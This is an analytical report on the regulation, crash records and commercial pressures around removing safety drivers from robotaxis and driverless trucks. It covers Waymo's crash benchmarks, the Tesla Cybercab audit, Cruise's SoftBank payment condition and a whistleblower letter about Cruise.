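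The UN rules contain few fixed pass marks. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single performance threshold. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, supported adoption but called the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

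### Federal law in the United States

NHTSA writes standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. None of these standards measures how well software drives. A Waymo with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet all of them however badly its software drives. NHTSA can investigate a dangerous vehicle and order a recall, but usually after the vehicle is on the road.

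Vehicles without manual controls are hard to certify under this system because some of the standards assume a human driver. Zoox, which Amazon owns, asked for an exemption and received it on 30 July 2026, but it still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plan, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). If the group is right, a company can get formal approval with little evidence about how its vehicles drive.

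Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without asking for approval, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Tesla had told NHTSA that the vehicles met every applicable standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

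An exemption allows at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said that the limit won't apply to the Cybercab. According to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies with the rules. Even if Tesla wins, the result won't show how often the car fails to brake, because it will settle only whether a car may lack a brake pedal.

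In 2025 NHTSA opened an exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States and relaxed some crash-reporting requirements. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had begun work on eight sets of rules within a year, including one on brake pedals, but that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is also developing requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. Those requirements would matter more for the decision to remove the safety driver than any change to the rules on pedals or mirrors.

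As of December 2026, no federal law required a safety case. The BUILD America 250 Act would have required one for driverless trucks, and a House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). Despite that headline, the full House never voted on the bill (Land Line, *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms*, 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, which covers driverless vehicles more broadly and would override state rules, passed a committee-stage vote by 12 to 11 in February (Fox News, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). It was still pending in late May.

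### Can officials check what they approve?

Prior approval puts some evidence in front of an outsider before the launch, which Arizona's self-certification system doesn't. It adds very little rigor, though, if the official only checks that the safety case is complete, because the company can propose its own target and supplies the data. Approval can also miss a serious fault, as it did with Cruise, which held permits from both California agencies when its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The written statement that Arizona requires would not have caught that fault either.

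Officials would learn more by rechecking a random sample of the company's own analysis than by taking a test drive, which would reveal little more than a demonstration run does. Suppose a company has wrongly classified 5% of its safety drivers' takeovers as harmless. An official who replays 60 randomly chosen takeovers has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Two or three engineers could do this in a few weeks if they had the recordings and could run the simulator.

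Regulators often lack much simpler data, such as mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, points out that most companies don't report their mileage to the federal government, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone. California's revised rules expand mileage reporting.

NHTSA's file on the Cybercab names one investigator, one reviewer and one approver. Others may be working on the case, so the agency's staffing is hard to assess, but Tesla presumably has far more people who understand the vehicle. An agency in this position depends on the company to explain its own evidence.

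### Refusals, delays and suspensions

Federal rules require someone to place warning signs on the road when a truck breaks down. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo asked federal truck regulators to let them use warning lights on the cab instead. They submitted studies in which motorists reacted similarly to the lights and the signs. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that the Biden administration rejected the request and then announced its own study of the warning devices. Aurora challenged the decision in court, and in October 2025 the Trump administration granted it a limited waiver that the government has to renew every three months. The dispute was about roadside warnings, so regulators had refused the request without judging how well the trucks drove.

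Public examples of a regulator refusing an application outright because the vehicle drives too badly are hard to find. This doesn't prove that regulators approve everything, because a company may withdraw an application or never file one it expects to lose. An agency can also leave an application undecided. General Motors applied in February 2022 to deploy the Cruise Origin, a vehicle without a steering wheel, and had no decision when it abandoned the vehicle in July 2024. In February 2024, California's utilities commission suspended Waymo's request to expand to Los Angeles, but approved it on 1 March.

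Regulators have been firmer after something went wrong, as they were with Uber in Arizona and with Cruise and Pony.ai in California. A suspension is easier to justify than a refusal because officials can point to a crash instead of a disputed forecast, but it comes too late to influence the original decision to remove the driver. An agency can refuse a permit only on grounds that its rules recognise, which is the reason California's utilities commission gave for not delaying Cruise's permit to charge fares.

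### The arguments for each system

Speed is the most practical argument for self-certification. If officials had taken 60 days to approve each of the fourteen major releases in Cruise's first million driverless miles, the reviews would have taken more than two years, and some of the delayed releases would have fixed dangerous faults. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece, criticizes the state's permitting as slow and bureaucratic. A regulator can reduce the delay by approving the company's process for updates and reviewing only major changes, as Beijing does. Removing the safety driver for the first time would be a major change under any sensible definition, and it happens once per system, so a review of a few months is easier to defend for that step than for routine updates.

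Defenders of self-certification also argue that a company liable for its crashes has a strong reason not to launch too early, and that it knows the vehicle better than any official. But liability compensates people only after they are injured, and it may not deter a start-up that is running out of money. Cruise's payment to the pedestrian it dragged was about twice the insurance that California required for its driverless test permit. General Motors could afford the difference, but a smaller company might not have been able to.

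One argument for relying on companies' expertise is that regulators can't yet set a good test. Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that "there isn't agreement yet on what an appropriate performance standard is". He prefers a safety case that the company writes. The truck bill would have combined the two systems by having the manufacturer certify its own vehicle and support the certification with a safety case, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. Officials can notice that a company has changed its target after seeing the results without being able to build a driving system themselves, but they do need some expertise. US aviation regulators delegated much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and approved a plane whose flight-control software contributed to two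 crashes that killed 346 people.

The first argument for review by regulators is that they are more independent than the company. The people at a company who decide when to remove the driver are also responsible for its launch dates and budget. Waymo's Safety Board, for example, includes product executives. Government officials are not neutral either. Arizona's 2015 order was meant to attract developers, Chinese cities compete for them, and NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told the Associated Press that his agency was "really excited about the promise of this technology". But an official who wants the industry to succeed usually has less at stake in one company's launch than its chief executive does.

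Review also gives a say to people who share the road with these vehicles but never agreed to take part in a test. A first launch involves only a few cars, so the usual objection that delay also leads to deaths is a weak argument against reviewing it. California's revision of its rules shows what the public can contribute. Local transport agencies and consumer advocates spoke at a hearing on the draft in June 2025, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. After years of complaints about robotaxis blocking fire crews, emergency officials can now tell companies to clear an area, and the companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave.

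## Crash records after removal and the return of safety drivers

On city streets, Waymo's driverless vehicles have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. For most other American operators, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Several companies, including Waymo, have also had to stop driverless operation, put safety drivers back in the driver's seat, or withdraw from some roads.

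### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo compares its vehicles' crash record with that of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its fleet had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in these areas by the end of June 2026. The comparison includes crashes that other people caused.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
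|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo publishes the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the crash counts can be calculated from these. The ranges cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

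The serious category contains only three crashes. Waymo classifies severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, which is still large.

The data don't yet show whether Waymo's vehicles are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test this. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that RAND's method requires if nobody dies. But Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's vehicle may not have been at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate includes such cases. Even if this was the only death, the required distance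 rises to 435 million miles.

### How Waymo sets the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its vehicles drive most. The weighting matters because the benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

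Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag or serious crashes, which probably makes it look slightly worse in those two comparisons.

Another adjustment is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company's crash rate is comparable to the second figure, because it counts only the company's own vehicles and their miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the rate of 1.9 in RAND's 2016 study therefore makes the fleet look almost twice as bad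 as it should.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and it isn't adjusted for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. But an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, though drivers of newer cars may still be drunk or distracted.

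Empty robotaxis are a better reason to doubt the reduction in injuries, because an empty car has no driver or passenger to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless vehicles in crashes had no passengers. Robotaxi crashes injure people less often than human drivers' crashes do, and Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries. This is convincing evidence of an overall improvement, but the reduction in injuries would probably be somewhat smaller if every car carried passengers.

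### Peer review and an outside check

Waymo's methods come from papers by its own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

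The newer data show the same pattern. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Rear-end collisions fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88. In most of those 88, another vehicle probably hit the robotaxi. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, other vehicles hit the automated vehicle about eight times as often as it hit them.

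The best outside check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is a 68% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 76% that accounts only for chance. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

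Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 35%, because the IIHS count includes crashes without injuries and the benchmarks differ.

IIHS did its own analysis, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. On Waymo's data page, the institute's chief research officer, David Zuby, also praises the company's openness. Neither fact is evidence that the result is wrong.

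### What federal reports show about Tesla and Zoox

The crash counts of other companies are hard to interpret without mileage. IIHS found ten crashes involving Zoox vehicles from 2021 to 2024 that a driver would probably have reported to the police. That would be a poor record over a million miles but a good one over ten million, and Zoox doesn't publish its mileage.

Dividing Tesla's 36 reported robotaxi crashes by the million unmonitored miles it has announced would give a misleading crash rate, because a monitor was aboard during at least two of the crashes. To calculate the rate without a monitor, an outsider would need the number of unmonitored crashes and unmonitored miles for the same months and cities.

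Companies also fill in the federal form differently. For a driverless vehicle, Waymo enters "none" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang searched the 2021–2024 reports for "none" and found 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

In a single-author preprint, Jang tries to avoid the mileage problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates, using a language model to classify the companies' written accounts. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. However, about four in five of the driverless crashes were Waymo's, and the comparison ends in 2024, before Tesla's service opened, so it provides almost no evidence about Tesla.

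The written accounts also come from the companies involved. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The language model, which was given only the written accounts, identified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in seven of those crashes.

### A good record does not justify the first launch

Waymo first removed its safety drivers in October 2017. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported that its first million driverless miles had included two collisions serious enough for a police report. With two events, the 95% range is 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles, and the human rate of about 3.3 is well within it. Waymo's vehicles may have been safer than human drivers from the start or become safer between 2017 and 2023, but this record can't show which.

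The supervised evidence from that period was also limited. Schwall and colleagues studied only enough miles to detect moderate to large differences, even for minor collisions.

Later mileage can't show how safe the early miles were, because the early miles hardly affect the total. The 74,000 miles Waymo had driven by September 2020, just before it opened its service to the public, are less than 0.03% of the 271.3 million total. If Waymo's vehicles had caused injury crashes at ten times the human rate during the first million miles, that would add about 37 crashes to the present total of 183, and the overall rate would still be 78% below the human one.

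The software and hardware have changed as well. Waymo combines all its versions in one comparison because smaller groups would have too few crashes to analyse. This is a sensible way to measure the whole programme's effect, but most of the result comes from recent vehicles. The fleet is also hundreds of times larger than the first one, so it encounters rare failures that ten cars would seldom meet.

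Crash records are also subject to a selection effect, because the longest ones come mostly from companies whose launches turned out well. Waymo and Cruise both removed their safety drivers after publishing mostly mileage and descriptions of their procedures. Waymo went on to build a long and good record, while Cruise had a worse one and closed. Looking only at later failures, such as Cruise's crash in 2023, creates the opposite bias.

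Waymo accepts part of this argument. It says it decides before release whether a version is safe enough, and uses later crash data to validate its review process. The crash data would be stronger evidence if Waymo published its predicted crash rates before each launch. If a review predicted 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet then had 0.67, outsiders would have good reason to trust the next prediction. Without a published prediction, they know only that Waymo approved the release and that it went well.

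### Three ways to step back

A company can suspend driverless operation altogether, keep its vehicles on the road with safety drivers, or continue without safety drivers but exclude some roads or conditions. The last option costs the least because most of the service continues without extra staff.

| Case | What changed | Trigger | How it ended, or condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, California, November 2021 | Suspension of driverless tests | A car hit a lane divider and a road sign | No new driverless permit by the end of 2022 |
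| Cruise, May 2024 | Restart with safety drivers | The October 2023 crash and the suspension that followed | Cruise never resumed driverless operation |
| Aurora, Texas, May 2025 | An observer in the driver's seat | A request from the truck maker, PACCAR | Still in place at the end of 2025 |
| Waymo, four markets, May 2026 | No freeway rides | Problems in construction zones | Resumed by November after a software update |
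| Waymo, all freeway markets, November 2026 | No freeway rides | A state ban after cars entered a construction zone | Waymo must satisfy California's DMV that it has fixed the problem |

Pony.ai's crash happened in Fremont on 28 October 2021, about six months after California let the company test without drivers. Nobody was in the car and nobody was hurt. A diagnostic check wrongly flagged the car's position as inconsistent and shut down the driving system, and the car crashed less than 2.5 seconds later. An alert safety driver might have prevented the crash. The failure was in the car's fallback, which engineers can test on a closed course by triggering false alarms.

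The DMV suspended the driverless permit three weeks after the crash. In March 2022, Pony.ai recalled three cars to correct the software. It could still test with safety drivers until May, when the DMV revoked its permit for that testing because of the safety drivers' driving records.

Cruise stopped running all its driverless cars after the October 2023 crash, and soon afterwards it stopped running its supervised ones too. In April 2024 it had people drive its cars in Phoenix to update its maps. In May it resumed automated driving with safety drivers, and it later did the same in Texas. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, before Cruise had removed the safety drivers again.

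Restarting with safety drivers was cautious, but supervised driving was unlikely to confirm that Cruise had fixed the dragging fault, just as it had been unlikely to expose the fault in the first place. Only staged tests or simulation could check the fix.

Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without anyone in the driver's seat at the start of May 2025. About two weeks later, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced that an observer would move into that seat. PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, had asked for this because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety and that its system would still do all the driving. It planned to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without the observer.

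If the observer never takes over, Aurora's trucks still meet the strict definition of driverless operation, but outsiders would need a record of interventions to confirm it. The episode also shows that a company can be satisfied with its safety case when its supplier is not. PACCAR built the brakes and steering and would share the blame if they failed.

### Waymo's two withdrawals from freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. On 21 May 2026, it paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to improve how its software handles construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

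Waymo did not name an incident, but a passenger had just posted a video from the Bay Area. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reported his claim that the car had driven through cones and sped past construction trucks with police behind it. He may have exaggerated, but the DMV later said that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, the day before he posted the video.

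In its defence, Waymo said that its vehicles safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, one failure per million passages would still mean a failure about every 100 days. The figure also includes city streets, where the cars drive more slowly and the workers' vehicles are smaller, so it is little evidence of how safely the cars handle construction zones on freeways.

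In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive at speed into lanes closed for roadworks, according to UA.News' *Waymo suspends robotaxi rides on US highways*. Freeway rides later resumed. On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone, and on 11 November the DMV banned the company's driverless vehicles from California's freeways. Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market the same day, including Austin, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

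UA.News writes that a Waymo's attempt to get around a police roadblock on 6 November had nothing to do with the ban, but the DMV's spokesman told Kelety that the ban followed both incidents. The only danger he described was the repeated entry into construction zones.

The second withdrawal is more worrying than the first. In May, Waymo found a weakness and stopped before anyone was hurt. It then judged its correction good enough to carry passengers again, and within six months its vehicles made what looks like the same kind of mistake. The November fault may have been different, but Waymo should have reviewed how its vehicles would handle many kinds of construction zone before returning to freeways.

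Waymo's published crash comparison excludes freeways, so no one could have found a warning in it. Infobae reports that Koopman objects to such figures because they can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. The November incidents, which involved no collisions, support his objection.

Waymo has also narrowed its operating conditions because of floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed instead of stopping. The same day, Waymo added restrictions on driving when its vehicles might encounter floods on faster roads, while it worked on a permanent fix, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. A month later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather.

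Regulators forced Pony.ai and Cruise to pull back from driverless operation, and Aurora did so at a supplier's request. Waymo returned its safety drivers in 2018 and left the freeways in May 2026 without a public order to do either. None of the companies said that its crash rate had exceeded a limit it had set in advance.

### Launching in new cities

Waymo follows much the same routine in each new city: mapping, supervised driving, employee rides, and then public service. The last step has become much faster.

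| Area | Driverless tests or employee rides | First driverless public service | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2017 | October 2020, after trials with selected riders | 3 years |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | November 2022 | 8 months |
| Los Angeles | Early 2023 | October 2023 | About 8 months |
| Austin | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 months |
| Miami | November 2025 | January 2026 | 2 months |

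These intervals are only a rough measure of caution, because part of the time in each city went to permits and business arrangements. Waymo needed permits from California's utilities commission before it could carry the public in San Francisco and Los Angeles, while Texas and Florida did not require a comparable review. In Austin, it also had to prepare a joint service with Uber. In some cities, Waymo also limited the first public rides to selected people.

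The crash data give some support for moving faster. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, although the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Atlanta was a new city with different streets and weather, and Waymo's injury crash rate there was 87% below the benchmark over 8.6 million miles. If the software drives about equally well in each city, most of the evidence from one should apply to the next.

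The evidence from Atlanta is much weaker for serious crashes. Waymo lists a 100% reduction there, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time.

Keeping the employee phase short also loses little crash evidence. At Waymo's current injury crash rate, fifty vehicles each driving 100 miles a day would average 0.2 injury crashes in two months and 0.8 in eight, so neither period is long enough to measure the crash rate in the new city. Two months may be enough to test the map, the pick-up points and the support staff.

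A longer employee phase includes more kinds of weather. Miami's fell entirely in the dry season, although supervised driving had started earlier in the year. Good results in Phoenix or Los Angeles don't rule out local hazards such as the floods that stopped service in four southern cities in May 2026.

The shorter intervals therefore seem justified for ordinary city driving, where Waymo has a large record and similar results in several places. When a new city has a hazard the fleet has rarely encountered, a fast launch relies on Waymo's judgment that its existing evidence still applies. Waymo could support that judgment by publishing how often safety drivers had to prevent a collision in the new city and in older ones, and by delaying the launch whenever the new city's rate was clearly higher. It has not published these figures, even though by July 2026 it was starting driverless employee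 rides in four cities at once.

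## Deadlines, investors and labour costs

If safety evidence determined when a company removed its safety drivers, we would expect the company to have set its criteria beforehand and postponed the launch whenever results fell short, even at great expense. If commercial pressure determined the date, we would expect launches to cluster around funding terms, public promises and rivals' moves. Both may also play a part, with evidence setting a minimum and executives then choosing the day that suits the business.

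This mixed view also predicts launches close to deadlines, so it is hard to distinguish from the commercial view. But if the results are poor when a deadline arrives, the mixed view predicts that the company will miss the deadline, while the commercial view predicts that it will launch anyway or lower its standard.

### Six promised dates

| Company | What it planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
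| Waymo | A ride service by the end of 2018 | Opened on 5 December 2018, with safety drivers |
| Cruise | A driverless service in 2019 | First public driverless rides in early 2022 |
| TuSimple | A driverless run by the end of 2021 | Run on 22 December 2021 |
| Tesla | No observers by the end of 2025 | First public rides without one on 22 January 2026 |
| Motional | Driverless rides by the end of 2026 | Began on 2 December 2026 |
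| Nuro and Uber | A public launch in late 2026 | Moved to early 2027 |

Three of the six launches met their dates, all with less than a month to spare. The deadlines may have influenced these launches. If the launch decisions had depended only on evidence, at least one system might have passed its tests months early. But the timing may also reflect how large engineering projects usually run, since they rarely finish early and teams often finish close to their target date.

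The missed dates are evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Cruise was more than two years late, and Waymo met its date only by keeping the safety drivers. Tesla's delay was too short to be strong evidence either way.

### GM's 2019 target

General Motors announced its target for Cruise at an investor event on 30 November 2017, just over three weeks after Waymo revealed its driverless tests in Arizona. Executives said it was important to be ahead of other companies (Krisher, *GM's Cruise delays autonomous ride service beyond 2019*). But Dan Ammann, then GM's president, told the same investors that safety would be "the deciding factor" in when to remove the driver (Vanian, 2017).

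By April 2019 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was declining to repeat the target, according to White (2019), in *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*. On 24 July Ammann, who by then ran Cruise, dropped the target, saying that Cruise needed many more test miles to reach the "level of performance and safety validation required", according to Symonds (2019), in *Cruise pushes back robo-taxi launch date*. Axios' *GM's Cruise* (2019) took the delay as a sign that GM was keeping Barra's promise to prove the cars safer than human drivers before deploying them.

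The delay also postponed a large payment. The investor SoftBank had promised Cruise another $1.35 billion once its cars were ready, which Cruise had scheduled for 2019, according to *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis*. The payment gave Cruise a strong financial reason to declare the cars ready, but the company could afford to wait. It had raised $7.25 billion in the previous year, according to Claims Journal's *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (2019). Ammann did not publish the required level of performance, so outsiders can't tell how far short the cars fell or whether Cruise later kept to the same level.

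### What SoftBank agreed to pay for

SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed in May 2018 to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, starting with $900 million. It would pay the other $1.35 billion when the cars were "ready for commercial deployment", according to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018), a notice to investors.

The contract, GM Cruise Holdings' *Form of Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2018), is more specific. It defines "Commercial Deployment" as the date on which Cruise is ready for its first commercial deployment of vehicles "in fully driverless operation". The payment then works as follows:

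1. Cruise can notify SoftBank in advance if it believes in good faith that it will probably be ready within 120 days.
2. Cruise confirms the deployment in writing within three business days of the date.
3. SoftBank pays within 50 days, provided that the deal has passed the US review of foreign investments and no law or order forbids it. The period can be longer if competition authorities have to approve the payment.

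Neither the definition nor the payment conditions include a crash rate, a minimum mileage, a permit or a paying customer. Under the contract, Cruise would give the notice and receive the money. SoftBank had a reason to dispute a premature notice, but if it wrongly refused to pay, it risked losing the 7% annual return on its shares and its veto over some company decisions.

On 1 February 2022 Cruise opened driverless rides to the public and announced that it had met the condition. Kyle Vogt, then its interim chief executive, said SoftBank had agreed to pay "when we started operating fully driverless cars", according to Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*. The condition could fit at least three dates:

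| Reading of the condition | Date met |
|---|---|
| Cruise operates cars with nobody in the front seats | November 2021 |
| The public can ride in them | 1 February 2022 |
| Cruise can charge for driverless rides | 2 June 2022 |

The last date is that of the state resolution that Cruise (2022) cited in a regulatory filing. On 28 February 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (2022) had moved Cruise from a pilot to full deployment, but only for cars with a safety driver. Journalists disagreed about whether Cruise had met the condition. Fortune (2022) reported in March that Cruise had met it in February, while Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank's $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise* reported that the company had yet to deploy vehicles in a ride-sharing business. The contract's wording favours Cruise, because it required only readiness. But a condition that could have been met on any of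 three dates over seven months is a poor test of whether a car is safe.

IoT World Today's *GM Ups Stake in Cruise* reported that SoftBank never made the payment. On 17 March GM agreed to buy SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and to invest the $1.35 billion itself, according to General Motors (2022). If Cruise gave notice on 1 February, SoftBank had until 23 March to pay, so the payment was not yet late when GM agreed to the purchase. GM Cruise Holdings' *Eighth Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2022), dated the day after the sale, kept the same wording for the condition.

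Cruise began driverless employee rides about three months before it claimed the payment, so the money doesn't obviously explain that step. It is a more plausible reason for the public opening, which Cruise announced at the same time as the payment. Fortune (2022) reported that Barra told shareholders the milestone brought Cruise closer to paid rides and to $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade. But she also said that Cruise had strong backing and no plans to raise more from the capital markets soon, so the company did not urgently need cash.

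Cruise employees also had a financial interest. Until March 2022, their share awards vested partly on a "liquidity event", such as a sale of the company or a stock market listing, so the people who judged whether the cars were ready could gain from progress towards a listing. GM valued the awards it had issued or authorised at about $4 billion. GM then removed the liquidity condition, so the awards vested with length of service alone, though their value still depended on how well Cruise did.

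### The anonymous letter

On 19 May 2022, two weeks before California's utilities commission approved Cruise's paid driverless rides, it received a letter from someone who claimed to work at Cruise, according to Automotive News' *Cruise accused of 'chaotic' safety culture by alleged whistleblower* (2022). The writer claimed to have been there for a number of years, Carscoops' *Whistleblower accuses Cruise of chaotic safety culture in letter to regulator* (2022) reported, and made four main complaints:

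- Cars regularly got stranded in traffic, alone or in groups, and staff sometimes had to tow them because they could not move them remotely.
- A documented safety concern went unaddressed for six months.
- Cruise hid information about crashes from employees who worked on critical safety systems.
- Employees generally did not believe that Cruise was ready to launch to the public, but feared admitting it "because of expectations from leadership and investors".

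A Cruise spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that several government agencies track and publish the company's safety record and that the record "speaks for itself". He also cited an April survey of more than 2,000 employees, in which 94% of respondents agreed that safety was a top priority at Cruise.

This reply hardly addresses the letter. An employee can believe that safety is a top priority and still think the cars aren't ready. Employees who are afraid to admit doubts at work may also hide them in a company survey. And official crash records mostly leave out stranded cars, which were the writer's most detailed complaint.

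The letter is weak evidence in other ways. According to Smart Cities Dive, The Wall Street Journal saw a copy but could not verify that the writer worked at Cruise. The writer had offered to help confirm this. The passages in The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* give no rate of strandings, and the writer calls the claim about colleagues' views a "subjective opinion".

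The complaint about stranded cars gained support on 28 June, when several Cruise cars blocked an intersection until employees removed them. This makes the writer more believable about daily operations, but it doesn't confirm what other employees thought. The letter is also about the public launch, not the first rides without front-seat staff in November 2021. The commission said it was looking into the concerns, but didn't say whether its members had known of the letter when they voted.

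### The cost of a driver per mile

A safety driver is paid by the hour, while a taxi service earns most of its money by the mile. The two are related by a simple formula:

driver cost per paid mile = hourly cost / (average speed × share of miles with a paying passenger)

San Francisco's legal minimum wage in early 2022 was $16.32 an hour. If payroll taxes and insurance add 25%, a driver paid that wage costs $20.40 an hour. If the car averages 12 mph, including stops, and has a paying passenger for 60% of its miles, the driver costs $2.83 per paid mile. A fare of $3 a mile would then leave 17 cents for the car, its sensors, electricity, cleaning and remote staff. The table uses the same assumptions with a higher wage and a higher speed.

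| Hourly wage | Average speed | Driver cost per paid mile | Share of a $3 fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.32 | 12 mph | $2.83 | 94% |
| $16.32 | 25 mph | $1.36 | 45% |
| $25 | 12 mph | $4.34 | 145% |
| $25 | 25 mph | $2.08 | 69% |

A robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than the taxis it competes with, because its operator has to pay for laser sensors and software engineers as well as a driver.

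In September 2019 Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value from $175 billion to $105 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019). Its analyst Brian Nowak wrote that the bank had "underestimated how long safety drivers are likely to be present". The bank also cited slow progress in autonomous logistics, so safety drivers account for only part of the $70 billion cut. Waymo's first customer rides without drivers had already begun that summer, so the cut did not prompt them.

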